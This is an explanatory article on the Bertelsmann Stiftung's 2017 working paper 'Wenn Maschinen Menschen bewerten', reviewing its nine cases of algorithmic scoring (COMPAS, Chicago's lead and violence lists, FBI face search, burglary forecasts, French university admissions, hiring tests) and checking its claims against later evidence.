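# The 2017 working paper "Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten" by Konrad Lischka and Anita Klingel

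## What is the working paper, and why was it published in 2017?

*Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten* (2017) is a working paper by Konrad Lischka and Anita Klingel about software that scores, ranks or sorts people. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation in Gütersloh, Germany, published it in May 2017. In about fifty pages, it covers nine uses of such software, most of them in the United States, and draws one lesson from each. Lischka was a project manager in the foundation's Digitalization Taskforce and signed the preface with Ralph Müller-Eiselt, a senior expert on the same team. The paper does not list a job title for Klingel.

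The English edition, *When Machines Judge People* (2017), also has May 2017 in its imprint, but the foundation's catalogue entry for Lischka and Klingel dates it 10/07/2017, which could mean 10 July or 7 October. The translation has a few small errors. For example, it gives one American defendant's prison sentence as eight years, while the German text says eight and a half.

The paper is number 1 in the series "Impuls Algorithmenethik", in English "Ethics of Algorithms", and the Bertelsmann Stiftung ran a project of the same name from 2017 to 2022. Lischka and Klingel wanted to start a debate in Germany and offered the text as material for workshops, so they chose an open licence (Creative Commons BY-SA). It lets anyone copy and adapt the paper if they credit it, mark their changes and share the result on the same terms. Lischka and Klingel said the paper presented their preliminary thinking.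 The foundation describes it as an "initial interim assessment" within a larger inquiry into how digital technology affects people's participation in society.

### The basic terms

Algorithmic decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make or inform decisions by scoring, ranking or sorting people or places. A judge who reads a risk score still decides the sentence, but an employer's online test may reject an applicant before anyone opens the application.

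Lischka and Klingel judge every system by its effect on participation (in German, *Teilhabe*), meaning people's real chance to share in social goods such as work, education, credit and liberty. They argue that ADM can widen that chance, but only if its planners make this the goal from the start; otherwise it can easily deepen inequality. They don't formally define participation or offer a way to measure it, so their verdicts on particular systems rest on argument.

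Their third term, the socio-informatic process, means the software together with the people, institutions and consequences around it. For instance, a ranking of dangerous homes protects nobody if the city has no inspectors to send, and testing the software alone would not reveal this.

The preface distinguishes these systems from science fiction machines such as HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Wintermute, the artificial intelligence in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, which are conscious and have their own intentions. Each system in the paper is a program for one specific problem, without consciousness or intentions. Lischka and Klingel suspected that ADM had spread for years without much public debate partly because of these fictional images, since people who expect a thinking machine may overlook a credit score. They presented this as a guess and had no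 evidence for it.

### Germany in 2017

"Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten" presents mostly American cases to German readers because, according to its preface, the United States had years of experience with ADM, and the White House under Barack Obama had already issued a report on the challenges. Germany had much less experience. German courts used no software to predict risk, and only 6 percent of the country's 1,000 largest companies used computer-based procedures to select applicants in 2016. Automated face recognition was in use at seven airports, as part of a border control system called EasyPASS. Lischka and Klingel concluded that Germans could still decide how they wanted to use such systems and could learn from other countries' mistakes.

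Lischka and Klingel wanted that debate to include whether to use algorithmic decision-making at all. They held that when a society has chosen to pool a risk, as it does through public health insurance, software must not shift that risk back onto individuals.

Lischka and Klingel describe more automated assessment in Germany in their case chapters than in the preface. Fourteen pilot projects and tests of software that predicts where crimes will occur were running or in development. The railway company Deutsche Bahn had announced a trial of face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station. Credit scoring was well established, with its own section in the Federal Data Protection Act, and in 2014 the Federal Court of Justice had ruled that Schufa, a private credit bureau, could keep the weights in its formula secret. The survey behind the 6 percent figure also found that four in ten job seekers had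 encountered automated selection at least once. Both figures can be true, because people apply to many firms and not only to the largest, but the 6 percent figure alone makes automated selection look rarer than it was for applicants. The claim that Germany still had time was therefore much stronger for courts than for credit scoring, where it was weak.

The argument also holds only if Germany could repeat other countries' mistakes, which Lischka and Klingel sometimes doubted. For example, they saw little danger of a single university admission procedure dominating as in France, because German universities set their own criteria.

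### The template and the nine cases

Lischka and Klingel did desk research, collecting journal articles, official reports, studies by campaign groups and a good deal of journalism that others had published. They describe each case using a fixed template, which starts with a short summary and then covers the system's output, its data and decision logic, the consequences for people, any evaluations, and the opportunities and risks. Five of the nine cases end with a section on the situation in Germany. They included the parts on consequences and evaluation to cover the whole socio-informatic process.

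Each case then receives one "need for action" (*Handlungsbedarf*), the corrective lesson that it is meant to illustrate.

| Case | Need for action | Concern behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of reoffending in US courts | Ensure falsifiability | Some wrong predictions never come to light |
| Chicago police list of people at risk of violence | Ensure proper use | Institutions use a tool for another purpose than the planned one |
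| Lead poisoning in Chicago | Identify an appropriate logic model | Efficiency gains hide the question of whether the means suffice |
| Poverty maps from satellite images | Make concepts properly measurable | Social concepts are hard to turn into numbers |
| Face recognition at the FBI | Ensure comprehensive evaluation | Use spreads before anyone has checked the effects |
| Online personality tests for job applicants | Ensure diversity of ADM processes | A few systems dominate and people cannot avoid them |
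| University places in France | Facilitate verifiability | Outsiders cannot check a secret procedure |
| Predictions of where crime will occur | Consider social interdependencies | Effects depend on complex reactions in the surroundings |
| Credit scoring in the US | Prevent misuse | Scores serve purposes for which they are unsuitable |

The neat pairing is a simplification, and the authors say so: in practice several of these faults often occur in the same system.

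### The template at work: lead poisoning in Chicago

Almost 90 percent of Chicago's housing dates from before 1978, the year the United States banned lead paint. Lead permanently damages children's brains, and the danger grows once they start to crawl and put their hands in their mouths. Yet the city could order repairs only after a child in the home had tested positive. To find the danger earlier, the Chicago Department of Public Health and the University of Chicago developed a model that ranks children and buildings by risk.

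The working paper takes its description of the data and decision logic from the developers' own account, *Predictive Modeling for Public Health* (Potash, Brew and colleagues, 2015). The developers had 2.5 million blood tests, taken from about one million children between 1993 and 2013, and the records of 120,000 home inspections. They trained the model only on what the department knew before a chosen cut-off date. The model then ranked children who had not yet been poisoned, and the developers checked how many of the top 5 percent later had a high reading. They focused on the top of the list because the department could investigate only a fraction of cases. Details about the individual address, such as the building's age and condition and earlier poisonings there, improved the predictions most.

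Lischka and Klingel don't mention that the model also used census figures for race, education and health insurance, and an estimate of each child's ethnicity based on surname and neighbourhood. These data are relevant to their own standard. Potash and colleagues expected ethnicity to matter because discrimination had steered Black families into worse housing. Of the features that lowered the predicted risk, the share of white residents in the neighbourhood had the largest weight. This is less troubling than it would be in a courtroom, because a high score is meant to bring help, but Lischka and Klingel should have mentioned it.

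The consequences were still possibilities in 2017. The Chicago Department of Public Health could inspect high-risk buildings first, advertise blood tests in the worst streets, publish scores for tenants or approach landlords. The entry's section on evaluation is brief because the department was still validating the model before a citywide launch (Chicago Department of Public Health, 2016).

Lischka and Klingel reason that if the predictions are accurate, the city can direct its scarce resources to the children most at risk, which is better than spreading them thinly. But accurate predictions don't make those resources adequate. In 2015 the city had eleven inspectors and three nurses for the task, about a quarter of the staff of 2010. A better ranking might only offset the cuts, while the talk of efficiency draws attention away from them. Lischka and Klingel therefore call for an "appropriate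 logic model", an explicit account of the goal, the available measures and how those measures are supposed to achieve it. The design of the software could not settle whether the city needed more money or a different approach altogether.

This is a good argument, though a little unfair to the developers. Lischka and Klingel write that discussion of the model ignored the resources for inspection and repair. But Eric Potash, one of the developers, and his colleagues calculated that the department would need 76 years and $98 million just to inspect the city's 197,157 older buildings. They knew about the shortage and took the budget as given. The working paper also suggests that the city should perhaps prevent poisoning instead of encouraging blood tests, but prevention was the model's stated purpose. Potash says in the University of Chicago's *Predicting Lead Hazards* that "it's only useful if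 there's an intervention."

### What became of the lead model

The validation appeared three years later, when Potash, Ghani and colleagues (2020) published *Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Childhood Lead Poisoning*. They tested an updated version of the model on 6,812 Chicago children born in 2013 whose families received help from a nutrition programme for low-income households, and compared it with a simpler statistical model of a kind already in use in North Carolina. Of the 5 percent of children the new model ranked highest, 15.5 percent later had elevated lead levels, compared with 7.8 percent of the simpler model's top 5 percent and 4.9 percent of all tested children. The gap between the models was smaller on a general measure of how well a model separates high from low risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new model scored 0.69 and the simpler one 0.64.

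So the model did improve the targeting, but its results also quantify the working paper's concern. The top 5 percent of the list contained only 16.2 percent of the later cases, and the top 20 percent contained 42.4 percent. A department that inspected the riskiest fifth of homes would still miss more than half of the children who later had high readings.

The city tried the model out while Lischka and Klingel were writing. Between October 2016 and September 2017, it offered free inspections to 478 higher-risk households with babies. Only 27 inspections took place, and inspectors found lead paint hazards in 20 of those homes. That rate, 74 percent, is close to the 84 percent in homes that the city inspected after a child tested positive, but 27 homes are too few to prove much. At the National Center for Healthy Housing's 2019 webinar *Getting Ahead of Lead*, a project member reported that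 a redesigned letter had raised the response by half, but only to 2 percent.

Later the city relied more on doctors. It connected the model to the electronic health records of local clinics, and the Chicago Department of Public Health's *Lead Safe API* offers health providers risk estimates for children under four. *Machine Learning Models Identify Kids at Risk of Lead Poisoning* (Spice, 2020) reports that by 2020 the department had set up an intervention programme based on the model, and that Chicago hospitals were doing the same. The department also continued to send assessors to homes where a child already had a reported high lead level, as it described in July 2024 (Chicago Department of Public Health, 2024).

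It is hard to say whether any of this spared children from poisoning, because the pilot counted inspections and hazards, not later blood lead levels. The Chicago Department of Public Health's *Childhood Lead Poisoning Prevention & Data Report* (2023) estimates that 70.2 percent of children had elevated levels in 1996 and 1.8 percent in 2021, and attributes the decline to strong policies, home inspections and the removal of hazards. Much of that decline came before the model existed.

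The logic-model question also has a deeper form, whether the intervention works, which Lischka and Klingel touched on only in general terms. In 2020 Potash and colleagues cited a review of earlier trials in which controlling household dust made little or no difference to blood lead. They also cited a randomised trial in Cincinnati, where comprehensive treatment of homes did not significantly reduce blood lead overall but did among Black children, who were at higher risk. If that pattern holds, the measure may help mainly the children whom a good ranking would find, so targeting would do more than stretch a small budget.

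### Limits of the method

The lead case shows both the use of the template and its weak points. Lischka and Klingel chose their cases to illustrate where action is needed, and they do not describe how they selected them. Nine such cases can show that a fault is possible, but not how common it is or whether ADM does more harm than good overall. Lischka and Klingel also collected no data of their own, so each chapter is only as reliable as its sources. The argument about Chicago, for example, relies on staffing figures from a single *Chicago Tribune* article of July 2015.

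The working paper relies especially heavily on Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), a mathematician's polemic against harmful scoring systems, for facts or arguments in the chapters on courts, hiring and credit. The bibliography lists the book twice, as 2016a and 2016b, next to an article O'Neil wrote for *The Guardian* that year. O'Neil chose examples to support a thesis, and Lischka and Klingel then selected from those examples. Other chapters have stronger sources. The one on face recognition draws on an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, and the one on poverty maps draws on a study in *Science*.

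## What did it find about courts and police?

Four of the nine cases in "Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten" concern criminal justice: a score for the risk of reoffending, a police list of people at risk of violence, the FBI's face search, and burglary forecasts. The evidence on the reoffending score is by far the best, because journalists obtained the results for thousands of people and published the data.

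### How COMPAS works

More than 60 tools for predicting reoffending were on the US market in 2017. One of the most common was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by the company Northpointe. It draws on 137 questions, none of them about race. Defendants answer some of the questions themselves, and officials answer the rest from criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), the article that made COMPAS famous, quotes several, including whether a parent was ever in jail or prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Defendants also have to agree or disagree that "a hungry person has a right to steal".

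The software turns the answers into points on many scales, some for risk and some for needs such as help with addiction. Northpointe kept the weights secret. To make the points easier to interpret, the software compares them with those of a norm group of 7,381 offenders who were assessed with COMPAS in US prisons in 2004 and 2005. It divides this group into tenths on each scale. On the "criminal personality" scale, for example, the lowest tenth had 23 points or fewer and the next tenth had 24 or 25, so a defendant with 25 points gets a score of 2. The user manual classes scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

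The result is therefore a rank. An 8 means that the defendant has more points than about 70 percent of the norm group, not that they have an 80 percent chance of reoffending.

### The Loomis case

Lischka and Klingel use the case of Eric Loomis to illustrate the score's influence. Police in Wisconsin arrested him in 2013 in a car that someone had used in a shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Both editions get his sentence wrong. The German edition gives eight and a half years, as does *Machine Bias*. According to Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the opinion of the state's supreme court, the trial judge imposed four years on one charge and seven on the other, to run one after the other, with six of the eleven years in prison and five under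 supervision after release. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives the same split.

The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk tools. Later the judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. The supreme court accepted this and upheld the sentence, but set limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report with a COMPAS score must warn judges that the formula is secret and that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. These limits are hard to reconcile with the case itself, since the judge had named the risk tools among the reasons for ruling out probation. Lischka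 and Klingel don't mention the ruling, although it came out ten months before their paper.

ProPublica reported a clearer example, the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw a high score for violence and imposed two years in state prison. After the creator of COMPAS testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said that this would probably have been the original sentence without the score.

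Low scores can also keep people out of prison. Lischka and Klingel cite Virginia, where judges using a risk tool sent almost half of nonviolent defendants to alternatives to prison in 2014. The state's prison population had grown by 5 percent since 2005, compared with 31 percent in the decade before. Lischka and Klingel do not compare Virginia with states that had no such tool, so it remains unknown how much the scores contributed.

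### The dispute over Broward County

The chapter's main evidence comes from Broward County, Florida, where officials used COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them with court and jail records, and followed 7,214 defendants for two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Lischka and Klingel write that the count of new offences included administrative ones, but ProPublica included minor crimes and left out traffic tickets and some breaches of local ordinances.

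| ProPublica's result | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who did not reoffend but had a medium or high score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of people who reoffended but had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of medium and high scores that proved right | 63% | 59% |

The figures in the first row caused the scandal. Lischka and Klingel describe them loosely, as the proportion of Black people with a high prediction and no new offence. A reader could take this to mean the share of high predictions that were wrong, but that share was slightly lower for Black defendants (37 percent) than for white defendants (41 percent).

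Overall, 61 percent of the defendants flagged as likely to reoffend did so, which Lischka and Klingel call slightly better than chance. This understates the score's accuracy, because 45 percent of all defendants in ProPublica's data reoffended, so random flags would have been right 45 percent of the time. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year files, and put the true rate nearer 36 percent. The mistake also inflated the share of correct flags, but it had little effect on the false positive rates, so the racial gap in those rates remains.

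The best-known reply came from three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They objected that ProPublica's reporters had tested the score on people awaiting trial, although its makers had developed it for people on probation or parole. They also objected that the reporters had grouped medium and high scores together, and argued that a difference in average scores between groups does not prove bias. They wrote that ProPublica had ignored established standards for testing bias and overstated weak statistical results.

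Under those standards, a given score should mean the same thing for both groups. Flores and colleagues found that it nearly did. Police rearrested 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants with low scores, 53 and 56 percent of those with medium scores, and 73 and 75 percent of those with high scores.

Some of the objections weaken ProPublica's analysis more than others. The first is a complaint about Broward County, which was using the score in exactly this way. On the second, the reporters repeated their test counting only high scores as flags, and the gap grew. Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged. But the finding that scores mean about the same for both groups is solid, and ProPublica's own third row also supports it. Equivant, as Northpointe has called itself since 2017, likewise faults the reporters in its *Response to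 ProPublica* for disregarding the groups' different reoffending rates.

Lischka and Klingel present Flores and colleagues as defending ProPublica's results as fair, and quote their sentence that racial differences in failure rates reflect "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system". In context, however, the sentence refers to the overall rearrest rates of 39 percent for white and 52 percent for Black defendants. Flores and colleagues also stated that they did not endorse risk scores at sentencing. But their mention of the criminal justice system is an important concession, because if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict rearrest equally well for both groups and still misjudge who commits crimes.

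### Why the two kinds of fairness conflict

ProPublica defined fairness as giving people who will not reoffend the same risk of a false flag whatever their race, while its critics defined it as a flag being equally reliable for both groups. Lischka and Klingel write that the two definitions they discuss are mutually exclusive, but they do not show why, and they describe the critics' version poorly, as the idea that every Black person should probably get a higher score.

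A small example shows the conflict. In two groups of 100 people, 50 people in group A and 40 in group B will reoffend. A score flags 60 percent of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 40 |
| Reoffenders with a flag (60%) | 30 | 24 |
| All flags (60% of them right) | 50 | 40 |
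| False flags | 20 | 16 |
| People who will not reoffend | 50 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50, or 40% | 16 of 60, or 27% |

The score treats the groups identically by the critics' standard, but harmless people in group A are much more likely to be falsely flagged than those in group B. Equalising that risk involves a trade-off. Raising group B's false-flag rate to 40 percent, for instance, would require eight more false flags, and only half of the flags in that group would then be correct.

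A group's false positive rate equals p/(1−p) × (1−v)/v × c, where p is the group's reoffending rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders who are flagged. If v and c are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores with many levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

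This supports the working paper's strongest point about COMPAS. Unless the software predicts perfectly, it cannot satisfy both definitions of fairness, so someone has to choose between them. In the United States, the public began debating that choice only after courts had used such scores for years.

### Errors that never come to light

Lischka and Klingel link COMPAS to a different need for action, falsifiability. Suppose a court rates 100 people as high risk and jails them all, though 40 of them would not have reoffended. Those 40 cannot prove it, so the only errors that show up are people with low scores who go free and commit crimes. An agency that learns only from visible errors will miss the scores that were too high, and it may make the system harsher with each revision.

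This argument holds only if a high score nearly always leads to jail, and in Broward County it didn't. ProPublica could count 1,282 people who were wrongly flagged because they were not in jail. The chapter's own evidence therefore shows that some wrong predictions can be discovered, at least for decisions before trial. The evidence is still lopsided, because judges may release the high scorers who look most promising, and their outcomes would then reveal little about the people kept in jail. Lischka and Klingel suggest probation with intensive supervision instead of prison for people with high scores. That would make more errors visible, though supervision can change how people behave and how often officers catch them.

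Lischka and Klingel do not separate this argument from a second claim, that prison itself can raise the risk of reoffending by drawing people into criminal circles. In the example, if prison turned 10 of the 40 harmless people into reoffenders, the records would show 70 correct predictions instead of 60, because the system's own ratings had led to the other 10. This second claim needs separate evidence about the effects of prison, whereas the first argument holds even if prison has no effect on anyone. Lischka and Klingel rely on Cathy O'Neil's book for the second claim. Bradley cites a more specific warning from the American Bar Association, that placing low-risk offenders among riskier ones may make them more likely to reoffend. If so, the harm would fall mainly on people whom the score had wrongly rated as dangerous.

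The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, and equivant still sells COMPAS. Outsiders have tried to work out its secret formula from public data, and *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) disputes some of ProPublica's claims about it while warning that scores may often be miscalculated. In Germany and the rest of the EU, the AI Act has since February 2025 banned predictions of individual crime based solely on profiling.

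### Chicago's list

Chicago's police introduced the Strategic Subject List in 2013 to prevent shootings by identifying people likely to shoot someone or be shot and offering them help. A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology developed the list with money from the US Department of Justice.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the first version, which had 426 names. Only 3 of the 405 people murdered in the city between March 2013 and March 2014 were on it. The list could therefore do little to prevent murders across Chicago, but this doesn't show that the ranking was random, because people on it were murdered at nearly fifty times the rate for the city of 2.7 million. The larger failure was in how the police used the names. RAND found that officers had no practical guidance on what to do with them and that commanders paid little attention. People on the list were no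 safer, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

RAND suggested, as one possible reason, that some officers had used the list to find suspects. The German edition says that staff "offenbar" (apparently) did so, but the English edition says "obviously". The evidence supports only the German wording. The case is still a good example of the need for action to ensure proper use, because a list of people in need of protection can easily become a list of suspects if police have detectives but no social programme.

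The 2016 list was a different one, with about 1,400 people and scores of up to 500. Police visited some 1,300 high scorers at home, often with social workers. In May 2016 the police announced that more than 70 percent of the people shot that year, and more than 80 percent of those arrested over shootings, were on the list. Comparing these figures with RAND's can't show progress, because they come from the police, cover shootings and not only murders, and had not been checked independently. The arrest figure may also be circular if officers looked for suspects on the list.

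RAND expected the list to save only 21 lives in a city with 468 murders a year, even with predictions ten times as good and interventions five times as effective. Chicago's police ended the programme in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general criticised the scores as unreliable and warned that people may have suffered consequences for arrests that never led to a conviction.

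### The FBI's face search

The FBI's system compares a photo of an unknown suspect with a database of more than 30 million pictures, most of them from arrests and convictions. The FBI could access 411 million pictures in total, including driving licence, visa and other collections. A search returns between 2 and 50 candidates. FBI analysts normally narrow these to one or two, but police in seven states could search directly, without this review.

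The FBI had tested only whether the right person appears in a list of 50 when that person is in the database. This happened in 86 percent of cases, just above the target of 85. The FBI had not tested shorter lists, although the default length was 20. It also had not tested how often the system proposes the wrong people, arguing that candidates are only leads. Yet a list of 50 contains at least 49 wrong people, and a lead can result in a house search or an arrest. Lischka and Klingel are right to call for a comprehensive evaluation.

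Lischka and Klingel's own estimate of the failures is weaker, because it assumes that everyone sought was in the database. They write that an 85 percent success rate still means 3,000 unsuccessful searches, or 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 that the states ran between 2011 and 2015. If only half of the people sought were in the database, the system would have missed 1,500 of them, and the other 10,000 searches would have returned only wrong candidates. The number of failures could therefore be far higher than 3,000, and most would be of the kind that the FBI never tested.

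The two editions also contradict each other on race. The English text says the criminal database holds more pictures of Black people than of white people, and the German text says the reverse. Lischka and Klingel draw opposite conclusions in the two versions about who is more likely to be matched, but neither conclusion follows from raw totals. A person's risk depends on what share of their group is in the database and how accurate the software is for that group.

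The FBI still uses face search, and the number of pictures it can search had grown to more than 641 million by 2019. In Germany, the face recognition trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station ran from 2017 to 2018. In January 2020, interior minister Horst Seehofer dropped plans for the Federal Police to use the technology more widely, but police in Hesse started live face recognition around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025.

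### Burglary forecasts

Precobs, a German program, and PredPol, an American one, forecast places, not people. Both rely on the observation that one burglary often leads to another nearby within days. Precobs uses the time, the loot, the type of building and the method of entry, and colours 250-by-250-metre squares by risk. PredPol marks the 20 riskiest 150-by-150-metre squares for each twelve-hour shift. Police then decide where to patrol.

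Lischka and Klingel report mixed results. PredPol employees found that their software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts in Los Angeles and Kent, but the comparison involved only four analysts. A 2014 evaluation of different software by RAND researchers found no evidence that crime fell more in districts that used it. In Milan, an unpublished study attributed an eight-percentage-point rise in the share of solved cases to forecasts. The studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Software can correctly predict where crime will happen without reducing it, if the extra patrols achieve little, and it can help police catch burglars without preventing many burglaries.

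Burglaries could fall in the marked squares simply because the burglars had moved elsewhere. Lischka and Klingel found no adequate research on this and use it as their example of social interdependencies. To settle the question, researchers would also have to count crimes in the surrounding streets and allow for unreported crimes, since the forecasts are based only on known cases.

Police in Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Baden-Württemberg tried Precobs in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe, where Dominik Gerstner of the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg found at most a moderate effect on burglary. The state dropped the program in 2019.

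## What did it find about university places, jobs, credit and aid?

Four other cases in "Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten" concern university places, jobs, credit and development aid. In each case, where people live can affect what they get.

### How France allocated university places

From 2009, French school-leavers applied for most courses through a national platform called Admission Post-Bac (APB). Each pupil could list up to 24 courses in order of preference. In 2015 APB allocated about 740,000 pupils to more than 11,000 courses, and 60 percent got their first choice.

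APB handled two kinds of course. Selective ones, such as the preparatory classes for the elite grandes écoles, ranked applicants themselves on their school records. Most ordinary degree courses could not legally select, but the software needed a ranked list for every course. A second algorithm therefore produced the missing lists, according to Cour des comptes' *Admission post-bac et accès à l’enseignement supérieur* (2017), a report by France's national auditors. When a course had too many applicants, this algorithm sorted them in four steps:

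1. **District:** applicants from the local school district (*académie*) came before everyone else.
2. **Relative preference:** within the district, priority went to those who had ranked the course highest among the ordinary degree courses on their list.
3. **Absolute preference:** among those still tied, priority went to those who had ranked it highest on the whole list, selective courses included.
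4. **Lot:** the computer drew lots among the rest.

Lischka and Klingel describe the second step differently, as a course's position after removing all courses with enough places. But Frouillou (2016), in *Admission post-bac*, gives the example of a pupil who lists a preparatory class, then a selective double degree, then law. Law is that pupil's first relative preference because the selective courses don't count.

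Suppose a law course in Paris has 100 places. Eighty Paris pupils put it first on their whole list, 60 put it first among ordinary courses but behind a selective one, and 300 pupils from elsewhere put it first. The 80 get in. If no selective course takes any of the 60, they draw lots for the remaining 20 places. The 300 from elsewhere have no chance, however good their grades.

The district rule tends to favour wealthier families, because many of the most sought-after universities are in Paris, where housing is expensive. The software has no data on parents' income, but the district acts as a proxy, a measured trait that stands in for another. Some parents moved to the right district shortly before their child's final exams.

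Lischka and Klingel write that pupils from the suburban districts of Créteil and Versailles had a much better chance of a place in Paris than pupils from Marseille or Lyon. That was true only if Paris pupils left places free. Frouillou found that Paris pupils alone outnumbered the places in law courses. One student she interviewed, a taxi driver's daughter from the suburb of Aulnay-sous-Bois, listed two Paris law faculties but got her third choice, in Saint-Denis. Lischka and Klingel also repeat the criticism that the district rule helped Parisians get into the grandes écoles, but the preparatory classes for those schools chose their own students.

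### Why pupils ranked strategically

The ministry told pupils to rank courses by preference. This was good advice for selective courses, which did not receive the order of a pupil's list, but risky for ordinary ones. A pupil who listed five preparatory classes and then law as a safe option could end up with none of the six, because other local pupils had put law first and filled it. Pupils who understood this had a reason to move a popular degree course up their list, or to avoid applying to selective courses.

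Lischka and Klingel partly blame another rule, under which an offer cancelled all of a pupil's lower choices. That rule itself did no harm, since pupils lost only courses they had ranked below the one they were offered. The problem was that the order of the list was used to decide who got in. This also added to social inequality, because pupils learned how the procedure worked from their parents and schools, some of whom understood it much better than others.

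The lottery caused the greatest anger but affected few people. In 2015, 3,187 school-leavers lost their first choice because of it, and about 700 of them ended up with no place at all. The older system in the Paris region was hardly fairer. The Cour des comptes estimated in 2006 that 27 percent of enrolments there bypassed the central procedure, often as favours. APB ended many of those exceptions, but it also applied the district rule more strictly than officials ever had. Lischka and Klingel don't compare APB with the older system, so they can show that it reproduced inequality but not that it made inequality worse.

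### The code that arrived by post

In 2016 the pupils' association Droits des lycéens asked the education ministry for APB's source code. The ministry first published a general description of the rules. After the commission that oversees access to official documents sided with the association, the ministry sent the code in October as about 20 printed pages without any explanation, according to Etalab (2017), the French government's open-data unit. A member of the Assemblée nationale asked whether the government might consider a more modern method than posting paper. The association put the pages online and asked volunteers to help decipher them.

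Lischka and Klingel use the episode to argue for verifiability, meaning that independent outsiders can check how a system works and what it does. The best evidence for this argument appeared five months after their paper. The national auditors read the code and found that until 2016 the algorithm had ranked pupils from French schools abroad above local ones, and had put most students who wanted to change course near the bottom, though neither rule had a basis in law.

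Acting on a complaint from November 2016, France's data protection authority, CNIL (2017), examined APB and ordered the ministry to stop making decisions about people solely by algorithm, as AFP's *Etudes supérieures* (2017) reports. Lischka and Klingel had written that universities made the final decision, but this was wrong for the courses that the second algorithm sorted. The higher education minister later told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that this order and the annulment of the circular that permitted the lottery had made APB unusable for 2018.

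### Parcoursup

The successor, Parcoursup, started in 2018. Pupils no longer had to rank their choices when they applied, which removed the main reason for strategic lists. Teachers' committees at each course replaced the lottery and now rank the applicants, including those for oversubscribed ordinary degrees. Grades count most, and the committees often use a spreadsheet for a first sort, as Actu Alt Plus' *Comment Parcoursup sélectionne les dossiers (2027)* (2026) describes. Residence still matters, because regional authorities set limits on applicants from outside the area. They also set minimum shares for scholarship holders.

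The government published the national algorithm's code in May 2018, as AEF info's *Le Comité éthique et scientifique invite à réfléchir au redressement des notes* (2019) notes. But that code only matches pupils to courses after the committees have ranked them. In January 2019 France's rights ombudsman, Jacques Toubon, asked the ministry to publish the committees' own sorting methods too, and objected to using an applicant's school as a criterion, according to Café pédagogique's *Le Défenseur des droits demande la communication des algorithmes locaux* (2019). A year later the auditors recommended publishing the committees' criteria. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council ruled that, after each admission round, courses must disclose their criteria and how far they had used algorithms. But a Paris court refused to order publication of the platform's complete source code, because the code contained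 security flaws.

French pupils can therefore see more of the code than in 2016, but they may still not know why a course rejected them. This also weakens Lischka and Klingel's reassurance about German universities, because separate criteria prevent a single rule from dominating but leave outsiders with thousands of procedures to check.

Parcoursup had a record 1,046,000 applicants in 2026, and 91.5 percent of the school-leavers among them received an offer (Boero, *Beaucoup pestent contre Parcoursup dans la rue*, 2026). On 26 October, after five weeks of protests, the government announced that it would replace the platform in 2028. For 2027 it promised clearer criteria, clearer reasons for rejections and 15,000 extra places in higher education (Yaktu, *Parcoursup évoluera en 2027 avant d’être remplacé en 2028*, 2026). The extra places address a shortage that no sorting procedure could remove.

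### Seven rejections

Kyle Behm, an American engineering student who had previously worked in supermarkets, was looking for a part-time job after successful treatment for bipolar disorder. Seven employers, including supermarkets, hardware stores and fast-food restaurants, turned him down for minimum-wage jobs after similar online personality tests. When his father contacted the companies, most offered Behm a job if he agreed not to sue. Behm filed a complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which was still investigating in 2017.

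The story comes from Cathy O'Neil, and the chapter has little firm evidence on how often such things happen. One test provider said that employers automatically rejected about 30 percent of applicants, while O'Neil claimed that machines alone assessed 72 percent of US applications. No one independent had tested whether the software worked. To show that personality tests are poor predictors of future performance, Lischka and Klingel cite a 2007 discussion among journal editors who had together reviewed more than 7,000 manuscripts. They call it "a meta-analysis of 7,000 publications", but it does not pool any results. The editors' scepticism still deserves attention as expert opinion.

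A better-documented example is Xerox Services, which hired 30,000 call-centre workers a year. Its software rejected applicants with long commutes because they tended to quit sooner. The company dropped the criterion when it realised this could exclude people from poorer, mostly Black neighbourhoods. The prediction may have been accurate, but an applicant's address also indicated wealth, as in France, and in this case race.

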